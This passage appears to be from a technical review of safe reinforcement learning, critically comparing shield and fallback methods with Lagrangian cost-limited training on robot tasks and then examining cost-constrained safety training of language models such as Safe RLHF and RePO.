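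Guarded's lead at the high stage is also less certain than it appears from the averages. The 95% confidence intervals for Guarded and the Lagrangian policy overlap on the cart task, but not on the pendulum or underwater tasks. These intervals cover how one trained policy's return varies with the starting position, but not variation between training runs, which was very large in Spoor and colleagues' experiments with Lagrangian methods. Malaniya and colleagues ran no significance tests against the Lagrangian baselines. The difference between 99% and 100% on the treasure task is a single trial, and even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

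They also chose Guarded for this comparison after seeing how all six settings performed. With the low-return underwater policy, the next looser setting reached the goal in 77% of trials, and the one after that in 45%. The theorem still holds in these cases because it covers only what happens eventually. An episode can end before the fallback has had enough time.

Errors in the critic are less of a problem. At the most cautious setting, Malaniya and colleagues added random noise to the critic's estimates at 200 times the scale of the wrapper's margin, and every trial still reached the goal. The underwater return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly what the fallback earns alone. A useless critic therefore removes the benefit of the learned policy but doesn't stop the fallback from reaching the goal.

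### How much return strict safety gives up

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield with a learned model on ten tasks in which danger and reward often conflict. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two shields that use an exact model: Bastani's model predictive shielding and the dynamic version by Banerjee and colleagues. Each result is an average over five training runs. Numbers in brackets in the table are estimated probabilities that an episode has no violation. The table lists only returns for its two shields because both were perfectly safe on every task at the end of training.

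| Task | Shield with learned model | Dynamic shielding, exact model | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.000) | 188 (0.910) |
| cartpole2 | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| mountain_car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| obstacle | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
| obstacle2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
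| obstacle3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) |
| obstacle4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) |
| road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| road_2d | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The shield gave up the most return for safety on cartpole2, where a cart must keep a pole upright and earns reward for reaching a target velocity. It earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's return because its backup is a linear controller that holds the cart near the centre with the pole upright, while the reward favours movement. An engineer who needs every episode to be safe would still choose the shield, because nearly one in five PPO-Lagrangian episodes had a violation.

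CPO earned a return of 152 with a measured safety probability of 0.980, the same level that the shield's theorem guarantees on this task. For a designer satisfied with that level, CPO offers about five times the shield's return. However, the designer can learn CPO's safety probability only by training and testing the policy.

Strict safety doesn't always reduce the return. In mountain_car, an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to build up speed without hitting a wall on the far side. It earns 100 for reaching the top and loses a little for every push. The shielded agent earned the highest return and had no violations at the end of training. CPO's average return was negative, which means it seldom reached the top. In the original obstacle task, where the obstacle is not on the direct path to the goal, PPO-Lagrangian was perfectly safe and had a slightly higher return than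 either shield in the table.

Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the safety violations of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO to the CMDP itself, which limits only expected cost. But that limitation cannot explain PPO-Lagrangian's worst results. They set the cost threshold at 0.01. If an episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, a policy that meets this threshold can violate safety in at most 1% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had a safety probability of zero on four tasks, so it far exceeded the threshold there.

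PPO-Lagrangian's failure is especially clear in the road task, where the agent has to drive to a goal without exceeding a speed limit. The agent's undiscounted return is about 23 whether it speeds or not, and arriving early only makes the discounted reward a little larger. The multiplier started at 10 and each violation has a cost of 1, so the penalty for a single step above the limit should outweigh the gain from arriving early. Violating the limit in every episode should also push the multiplier higher. A trade-off between return and safety therefore cannot explain the result, but short training, unsuitable default settings or a mistake in the set-up could.

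PPO-Lagrangian met its limit in 23 of the 24 tests by Tomilin and colleagues, which used a looser limit and 500 million steps per run. Its results here are therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned multiplier could achieve. CPO is a stronger baseline in these tests, although it also fell short of 99% safe episodes on seven of the ten tasks. Each baseline has exactly the same average return and error bar on obstacle3 as on obstacle4, although the two tasks have different goals and obstacles, so some of those entries may be mistaken.

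Another difference is that the shielded agent trains with an actor-critic algorithm called A2C on imagined episodes inside its learned model, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn only from real steps. On cartpole, its task policy reached the best possible performance more than ten times as fast as theirs. Much of this speed may come from the model rather than the switch. Training a Lagrangian agent in the same model would separate the two effects, but Goodall and Belardinelli did not test this.

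The researchers acknowledge that directly comparing their shield with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO is not fair, because the shield starts with a backup controller and a verified safe set. The method treats the dynamics as unknown, but building the backup controllers required the equations of motion. For cartpole and mountain_car, the researchers derived a controller from a linear approximation of those equations and computed a region in which it keeps the system safe. The obstacle and road tasks were easier because a controller that brakes is enough. On Hopper, the backup acted at every step, so the result shows only how well the backup stands still.

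The two shields with exact models had a further advantage over the Lagrangian agent because Goodall and Belardinelli ran them without disturbances or sensor noise, so comparing these shields with each other is more informative. The dynamic shield, which plans a useful recovery, earned more than the plain one on six tasks, the same on three and less on one. On obstacle2 it averaged 20.2 and the plain shield averaged −1.8, which suggests that the plain shield rarely earned the reward of 30 for reaching the goal. However, results varied widely between runs, and the standard error of the 20.2 is 13.9.

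The safety figures cover only the end of training, so they leave out the learned-model shield's early violations. This shield is also slow. In a cartpole timing test, it took about 1.7 seconds to check one action with a 20-step recovery and 6.5 seconds with a 100-step recovery. CALF-Wrapper needs less than 0.3 milliseconds per step, and a Lagrangian policy needs no check.

### Violations while the agent learns

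Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with Lagrangian methods during training, in six simulated domains and on a da Vinci surgical robot. In three of the simulated domains, the agent steered a point past obstacles or through a maze. In a fourth, it navigated a shorter maze that it saw only as images. In the other two, it had to pull a block from among others, and one of these added a moving obstacle. The surgical robot, guided by an overhead camera, had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles.

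The baselines for Recovery RL included SAC with a multiplier on the safety critic's estimate, a version of RCPO, and a fixed penalty for violations. All the methods used SAC to train the task policy, and those with a safety critic used the same critic design and pretrained it on the same recorded violations. The comparison between Recovery RL and the Lagrangian agent therefore mostly tests the effect of using the critic's estimate as a trigger for another policy rather than as a term in the objective.

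Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and about 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The simulation results are averages over ten runs. On the robot, each method had three runs, and the baselines were an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one.

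The ratio combines successes and violations, which a designer may want to consider separately. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does an agent with 999 successes and 99 violations. The separate counts are more useful, and Recovery RL also does better on them. The earlier methods generally completed about as many tasks but with many more violations. On the standard block task, Recovery RL with a planning-based recovery policy had both the most successes and the fewest violations. The exception is the block task with a moving obstacle, where Recovery RL was safer but completed fewer tasks than the most successful baseline.

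This ratio also puts a Lagrangian agent at a disadvantage because the agent gains nothing by reducing violations below its limit, and it is supposed to use the full limit if doing so earns more reward. A stricter limit might have given it a better ratio, but Thananjeyan and colleagues did not search for one. They tuned the risk threshold ε and the critic's discount factor for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the baselines. However, they tuned the baselines' penalty weights heavily for each task, including the starting value of the multiplier.

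The Lagrangian method applies ε to the average estimated risk, while Recovery RL applies it to each action. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an agent takes two actions equally often, one with an estimated risk of 0.02 and the other with a risk of 0.18. The average is 0.1, so the Lagrangian agent meets its limit and may keep taking both actions. Recovery RL blocks the riskier action every time. The same ε is therefore a looser requirement for the Lagrangian agent, and its limit may allow some of its extra violations.

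On the block task, the Lagrangian methods were sensitive to their penalty weights, while Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across a range of thresholds at the critic discount factors tested. This is a practical advantage if each tuning run might break something.

Recovery RL also depends heavily on the recordings. It did much worse on the block task when the critic and recovery policy weren't trained in advance. Stopping their updates once the task policy started learning did much less harm. The training counts exclude the violations in the recordings. This doesn't bias the comparison with the Lagrangian agents, which had the same recordings, but it means the counts understate how much damage an engineer would have to accept. Thananjeyan and colleagues included a fixed penalty, which used neither the recordings nor the critic, because it worked surprisingly well.

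"Recovery RL: Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Recovery Zones" reports that its method generally reached better rewards sooner in training than the methods it was compared with. This evidence on return is also limited, because the reward plots leave out every episode with a violation.

Wagener and colleagues tested how a policy trained with their fallback method, SAILR, performs without the backup. SAILR trains the policy to be safe on its own, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli's task policy was still unsafe without the shield. SAILR and the constrained baselines had to meet the same limit on the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as the baselines. Its final policy had competitive returns and was safe without the backup.

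The comparison is more equal at deployment because both methods run a learned policy alone. SAILR still had an advantage during training because it could use a backup.

### Unequal requirements, assumptions and authors

Most of these results show only one trade-off between return and safety for each method. On cartpole2, the shield had a return of 30.7 with no violations, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 171 with violations in about 19% of episodes, so neither was better on both measures. To find out which method gets a higher return at the same violation rate, researchers would have to vary the cost limit and the switching threshold. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that this could change some conclusions, because lowering the training limit made SAC-Lagrangian safe even in its worst episodes on two tasks.

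The value of the prior knowledge depends on the project. If a factory already has a working controller, it is reasonable to compare a method that uses it with one that ignores it, and the fallback scheme's advantage is real. If engineers would first have to build the controller and verify a safe region, that work counts against the scheme. The Hopper result shows that this work may achieve little on a complicated robot. A Lagrangian agent could also use a working controller, for instance by learning to imitate it before training for reward under a cost limit. Comparing the fallback schemes with such an agent would show how much of their advantage comes from the prior knowledge and how much from switching.

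In all four studies, the researchers who ran the comparison had designed the fallback scheme. This is a reason for caution, because CPO's early advantage over Lagrangian methods disappeared when Ray and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym, and no outside researchers have yet run a comparable test of the fallback results described here. The results are not necessarily wrong, and Thananjeyan and colleagues clearly put work into their baselines.

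The table compares the methods' requirements and results. Returns for the fallback schemes are relative to the Lagrangian baselines in the same study.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Return | Violations in training | Violations at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian baselines | cost signal and limit; recorded violations in the Recovery RL tests | often highest where danger pays | many more than Recovery RL or SAILR | from no episodes to all of them in Goodall and Belardinelli's tests |
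| CALF-Wrapper, Guarded | fallback that reaches the goal; trained policy and critic | higher on all four tasks with high-return policies, mixed with middling ones | none of its own, as it starts after training | no data; every trial reached the goal |
| Shield with learned model | backup controller and verified safe set | higher on four of ten tasks, lower on six | some early on | none with the shield; task policy unsafe alone |
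| Dynamic model predictive shielding | exact model and backup controller | higher on three of ten tasks, lower on seven | none if the model is exact | none with the shield |
| Recovery RL | recorded violations | similar or more successes in most domains | far fewer for a similar number of successes | no separate test |
| SAILR | backup that is safe from the start state, with an estimate of its risk | competitive | a small fraction of the baselines' | safe without the backup |

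## Training with a multiplier and running with a backup

A robot can also use both approaches. During training, the task policy learns to avoid dangerous actions through a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and a backup or filter stops the dangerous actions that the policy still proposes. The two can interfere because the multiplier is updated from measured cost, which the backup prevents.

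### How overrides hide the cost

Suppose the cup robot trains with its backup switched on, under a limit of 0.05 bumps per trip. The multiplier λ starts at 2 and its learning rate is 1. The task policy steers at the vase on 30 of every 100 trips, but the backup always brakes in time, so the measured cost is zero. Each update therefore lowers λ by 0.05, and λ reaches zero after 40 updates. From then on the task policy learns from reward alone, and the time lost to braking is the only penalty for steering at the vase.

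Overrides also weaken the policy update. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next override.

A multiplier of zero isn't necessarily a mistake, because the robot and its backup together meet the limit. *FAITH* (2026) deliberately leaves safety out of the task reward, and no safety term competes with the return. Its task policy trains through the filter, so it can still adapt to interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy experiences the consequences of overrides and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. This approach is simple, but the filter has to stay because, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points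 out, the policy without the filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee. A multiplier is worth adding if the backup will later be unavailable, sometimes fails, or wastes a lot of time when it acts.

The multiplier then needs something other than executed cost to measure. Suppose 20 of the 30 overrides prevented a real bump and the other ten were needless. With a limit of 0.05 in each case, the possible signals move λ as follows:

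| What the multiplier measures | Amount per trip | Change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps that happened | 0 | −0.05 |
| Overrides | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| Bumps the proposed actions would have caused | 0.20 | +0.15 |

Engineers could also train with the multiplier alone and add the filter afterwards, a variant of the deployment-only filter that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists. Every bump during training then counts in the multiplier's updates. Because the filter isn't there to prevent those bumps, this training is better done in a simulator than in a real living room.

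### Pricing the proposed action

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL, a method that penalises an agent for proposing unsafe actions. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and trains a safety critic there. It then learns a harder task, using the critic in two ways.

At run time, the agent samples several actions from the task policy and uses the critic to discard those with an estimated risk above a threshold ε. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If no sample passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. SQRL has no separate backup policy, unlike Recovery RL, which was later evaluated with SQRL as a baseline.

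During training, the critic's estimate also enters the objective, which adds this term to the reward:

ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a′)).

Here ν is the multiplier and a′ is an action from the unfiltered policy. SQRL raises ν while the average estimated risk of such actions is above ε, so a dangerous action counts toward that average even if the filter rejects it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's discounted chance of failure stays below ε, provided that the critic is exact and every safe state has a safe action. The proof relies on the filter and would hold for a policy trained without the multiplier. Training with the multiplier can still help by making the policy propose acceptable actions more often. If only 1% of its proposals are acceptable, ten samples contain an acceptable one less than 10% of the time. If 30% are acceptable, they contain one 97% of the time. When no sample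 is acceptable, the agent takes the least risky one, which typically steadies the robot and earns little reward for the rest of the episode.

Both uses depend on the same critic, so an error in it affects both. Heavy discounting can also keep the filter and the multiplier from responding to a distant danger, as it can in Recovery RL. At SQRL's default settings, the critic's estimate for a failure that is certain to occur in seven steps is about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared a critic trained this way with the exact answer on a simple control problem. The critic identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

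In the experiments, an agent using SQRL to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits fell 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 with SQRL, and about three times as often with ordinary SAC. In a task that involved turning a cube in a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC performed the task better.

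The comparison with SAC removes the whole safety critic, and so both the filter and the multiplier. One baseline comes close to a multiplier-only version. It starts from SQRL's pretrained policy and, when it learns the value of actions, subtracts the safety critic's risk estimate scaled by a multiplier. SQRL dropped the cube less often than this baseline too, but Srinivasan and colleagues show the results only as curves, and the baseline applies the penalty in a different part of the algorithm than SQRL does.

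### Limiting the number of rescues

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, instead count how often the agent is rescued. In their method, CISR, an automatic teacher supervises a learning agent, the student, and moves it to a safe state whenever it enters one of a set of trigger states. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the teacher will be absent after training, as motion-capture equipment in a laboratory would be.

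The student solves a CMDP with two limits, one on unsafe states and one on rescues. The solver trains the policy using PPO with the multipliers fixed, then raises the multiplier for unsafe states, rescues, or both, depending on which limits the student exceeded. Whether a rescue happens depends only on whether the student is in a trigger state. The teacher uses the student's average return and rate of violations to decide when to switch to another kind of rescue.

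The limit on rescues also gives a guarantee for when the student acts without the teacher. Suppose the cup robot's owner accepts 0.05 bumps per trip, and the teacher allows 0.04 rescues and 0.01 bumps per trip. Until the first rescue, a trip is the same with or without the teacher. Without the teacher, the robot can therefore bump something only on trips where the teacher would have stepped in or would have failed to prevent a bump. These make up at most 5% of trips.

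Turchetta and colleagues tested CISR on two simulated tasks. In Frozen Lake, the student crosses a grid of slippery squares without entering the water. In Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft on rough ground. The table gives the final policy's success rate without the teacher and the average number of failures per student during training.

| Training method | Frozen Lake success | Frozen Lake training failures | Lunar Lander success | Lunar Lander training failures |
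|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, no teacher | 77% | 3,076 | 89% | 1,251 |
| Multiplier and the best single kind of rescue | 85% | 0 | 79% | 3.5 |
| Multiplier and a learned sequence of rescues | 96% | 0 | 89% | 1.7 |

The teacher prevented nearly all training failures, but it did not reliably make the final policy safer. In the main Lunar Lander test, students trained with the learned sequence failed on 10.5% of landings once the teacher was removed, compared with 7.9% for students trained without a teacher.

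Some students also came to depend on rescues. In Frozen Lake, a soft reset returns the student to where it was one step earlier, and the teacher tolerates a few such rescues. Students trained only with soft resets stopped improving because they could recover from mistakes in a way they couldn't without the teacher. A hard reset sends the student back to the start and has a tolerance of zero. Students trained only with hard resets never reached the goal. The best sequence began with soft resets and switched to hard ones, but the teacher had to train 30 earlier students to find it.

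Turchetta and colleagues' results show the effect of adding rescues to training with a multiplier. They did not test a teacher without multipliers, so their results don't show how much the multiplier contributes when rescues are available.

### Charging for overrides or for proposals

Counting overrides requires no critic, so it works with any backup, including one that relies on simulation. However, it penalizes a needless override as much as a necessary one. If the backup is overcautious, λ rises and the robot learns to avoid safe parts of the room. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes finer penalties, such as one proportional to how far the filter changed the action. SAILR's penalty for overrides has a fixed size, whereas in CISR the designer chooses how many rescues to tolerate and the solver finds the penalty.

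A critic's estimate of the proposed action can distinguish a slight risk from a near-certain crash, and it can discourage a risky action that isn't quite bad enough to trigger an override. But the estimate is hard to check, because the agent seldom takes actions that the filter would reject and so collects little new evidence on whether they are dangerous. SQRL partly addresses this in its first phase by choosing actions just below the threshold, where the critic has the most to learn.

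For a robot that will lose its backup, penalizing the number of overrides has stronger theoretical support, because a low override rate bounds failures without the backup. SQRL has no comparable bound for its unfiltered policy. If the backup will stay and often intervenes needlessly, penalizing estimated risk is better, provided the critic is reasonably accurate.

### Pricing what the correction leaves over

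Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, correct unsafe actions instead of replacing them. A classical controller moves a simulated robot arm along a path, and a SAC policy adds a limited amount of torque. A learned Lyapunov function V is meant to measure how far the arm is from where it should be, and the safety condition is that V must shrink at a minimum rate. Since the rate of change of V is linear in the torque τ, the condition has the form b·τ ≤ c, where b and c depend on the state. The shield makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

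τ* = τ − b × max(0, b·τ − c) / |b|².

For example, if b = (2, 0), c = 4 and the proposed torque is (3, 1), then b·τ is 6, which exceeds c by 2. The shield subtracts (1, 0) and applies (2, 1). When b is nearly zero, the correction can become far too large. With b = (0.01, 0), an excess of only 0.1 produces a correction of 10. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the arm's instability without a load to both this effect and the policy itself. The average tracking error in that case was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller alone.

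The multiplier penalises the average violation of the same condition during training, but the shield is also active then, and the published code measures the violation after the shield's correction. Because the correction and the measurement use the same learned model, the remaining violation should be zero almost everywhere, and the multiplier should fall to zero as it did for the cup robot. In the reported run, the multiplier instead settled between 0.1 and 0.5, with violations around the limit, so the run probably did not follow the published code exactly. The code also passes the penalty to the policy update as one fixed number per batch, so the penalty alone gives the update no information about which torques to avoid.

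The ablation doesn't show what the multiplier contributed. With a load of 0.4 kg and normal friction, removing the shield from the trained system raised the tracking error from 0.247 to 0.397 radians, compared with 0.417 for the classical controller. These figures measure accuracy, not violations, and the policy had trained with the shield. An earlier version without the multiplier had an error 17% lower than the classical controller's with no load and 33% higher at 0.8 kg. But it had also trained on a different range of loads, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect.

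A shield that learns alongside the policy can also end up correcting most of the policy's actions. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trained one on a seven-joint arm, and it corrected 36% of actions when training started from scratch. When they resumed training from an earlier stage with nine variations, including changes to the reward, it corrected about 70% every time. They recommend retraining the Lyapunov function from scratch whenever the task or reward changes.

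### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of a combined system. Its simulated robots face different gravity, friction and mass in each episode. The shield estimates these conditions from recent movement, predicts the result of several candidate actions, and rejects those that come too close to an obstacle. A regulariser (a bounded bonus or penalty in the training objective) also steers the policy away from actions with high expected cost. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The last two columns differ in how many candidate actions the shield samples.

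| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With regulariser | With regulariser and shield, 10 samples | With regulariser and shield, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.75 |
| Point Button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 2.67 |
| Point Push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Point Circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| Car Goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 3.43 |
| Car Button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 2.64 |
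| Car Push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Car Circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

The largest improvement was on Point Circle, and most of it came from the regulariser. Adding the shield lowered the violation rate further on only two of the eight tasks with 10 samples, and on five with 20. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to randomness in the sampling and to errors in the shield's predictions.

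All these agents trained with a cost limit of zero. Measured cost can never be below zero, so overrides can stop the multiplier λ from rising but can't lower it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the problem that the cup robot had. It also has no version without a multiplier. Kwon and colleagues did test the shield without the regulariser, using RCPO as the base algorithm. It reduced violations compared with the baselines, but less than the full combination did. These results appear only in plots.

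Two other recent ablations each remove one mechanism without testing the other. *SafeDojo* (2026) removed the adaptive multiplier from the training of a robot policy. Task success rose from 60% to 68%, while the share of trials that were both successful and safe fell from 48% to 46%. About 68% of the successes were safe without the multiplier, compared with 80% with it. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing a run-time filter raised the average cost from 0.92 to 2.00 and lowered the return from 0.90 to 0.81. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the override and the training penalty for it, so its results can't separate their effects.

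There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 study that reports figures for a multiplier alone, a backup alone and both together, although a longer search might find one. Such a study would need to test each trained policy with the backup on and off, because a policy that has learned to act safely and one that relies on its backup can have the same safety record while the backup is running.

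## Cost limits in the training of language models

Researchers also use cost limits when the policy is a language model. The state is then the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the episode ends after that one action. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, R(x, y), and a separate cost model scores how harmful it is, C(x, y). The training problem is

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ d,

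where the averages run over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. Most versions also subtract β times the KL divergence between the model and a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. This keeps the model from drifting towards odd text that happens to score well.

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. A single ranking leaves annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, clear instructions for a crime are both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, following an annotation scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023).

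Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separate rankings made the annotators more consistent, with agreement rates of 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

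The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It learns from the rankings to give the more harmful answer in each pair a higher cost, and the labels fix the zero point. For an answer with cost C, the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful is σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C)). A cost of 2 means about 88%, a cost of −2 means about 12%, and a cost of 0 means 50%, the borderline between harmless and harmful.

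Dai and colleagues first required C ≤ 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. These limits are hard to interpret because, unlike a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which an engineer can check by counting, an average cost of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers.

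Training used PPO with a multiplier, but with a different update rule from PPO-Lagrangian's:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost and α is a learning rate. Suppose α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. A multiplier of 1 then rises by about 0.08, a multiplier of 2 by about 0.35, and a multiplier of 0.1 by less than 0.001. The rule never lets λ reach zero, but it reacts very slowly to new violations after a long safe period has made λ small.

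The policy update divides the Lagrangian objective, reward minus λ times cost, by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, for example, reward has a weight of 25% and cost a weight of 75%, so a high multiplier shifts weight from reward to cost without making the whole update larger. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, which keeps the penalty's total weight the same for every λ.

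The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new answers and annotations and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to expose the latest model's weaknesses. The test set contained prompts for the 14 harm categories, held-out prompts from public data sets and a tenth of the prompts the researchers had written. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

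When people compared pairs of answers, the final model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to people preferring its answers about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. These gains come from the whole process, including three rounds of new data, so they do not measure the multiplier's contribution alone.

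Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even models trained with weights of 1 and 2 improved less than the one with the adaptive multiplier. Seven values spaced this widely could easily miss the best fixed weight. When Spoor and colleagues tested more closely spaced weights on simulated robots, the adaptive multiplier did not always perform better.

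### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

As with robots, a limit on average cost allows some episodes to be much worse than others. In Safe RLHF, costs can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix also loosens the limit, because their low costs bring down the average.

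The RePO method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every safe answer has a cost of 0, however safe it is. In the example, the average cost becomes 2.5 and the penalty weight rises, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall. The policy update uses reward alone for safe answers and reward minus weighted cost for unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues point out that RePO's weight is not really a Lagrange multiplier. The average of max(C, 0) can't be negative, so no policy can bring it below a limit of 0, and the usual duality theorem may not apply. The weight can only rise, up to a cap that the designer chooses.

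The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a supervised method that learns from ranked pairs of answers. The cost model and GPT-4 judged safety on different sets of test prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
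| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF results show how low-cost answers can offset unsafe ones in the average. With Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's average cost was far below zero, but the cost model still classified more than 9% of its answers as unsafe. RePO lowered that share to about 4%. The reward model's helpfulness score rose by 1.01 with RePO but fell by 0.71 with Safe RLHF.

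GPT-4's figures are a better guide to the absolute level of safety, because RePO's training used the same cost model that produced the other column. GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(C, 0) change alone. This interpretation is more convincing for Llama3.2-3B, where they trained both models themselves, than for Alpaca-7B, where they used a model released by the Safe RLHF team. A much stricter limit on average cost might also have removed some unsafe answers, as it did in some of Tetteh and Fleming's robot tests.

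### Finding the multiplier before training

Changing λ during training is expensive for a language model, because the model has to generate new answers for each update of λ and then adjust to the result. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by calculating λ first. They rely on the KL penalty, which gives the best policy for any λ an explicit formula. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

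π_ref(y | x) × exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. The dual function is then

D(λ) = β × average over x of ln(average over y of exp((R(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d))/β)),

with the answers y drawn from the reference model. Engineers can therefore estimate D from one fixed collection of scored answers and find its minimum without training anything.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt half the time. The harmful answer has a reward 2 points higher than the harmless one and a cost of 1, the harmless one has a cost of 0, and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 1. With multiplier λ, the best policy gives the harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 2)). Lowering that probability to 10% requires a λ of about 4.2. Unlike the courier's problem, this one has a single best policy for each λ because of the KL penalty, so one training run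 with the right λ is enough in theory.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts and 128 answers to each. They calculated multipliers for eight target improvements in safety, then used DPO to train one model for each multiplier. In six of the eight cases, the predicted improvement fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured one, and in the other two, the measured improvement was larger than predicted. At λ = 0.75, for instance, the prediction was 2.82 and the interval ran from 2.49 to 3.07. Each model took about 15 hours to train on one 48 GB GPU.

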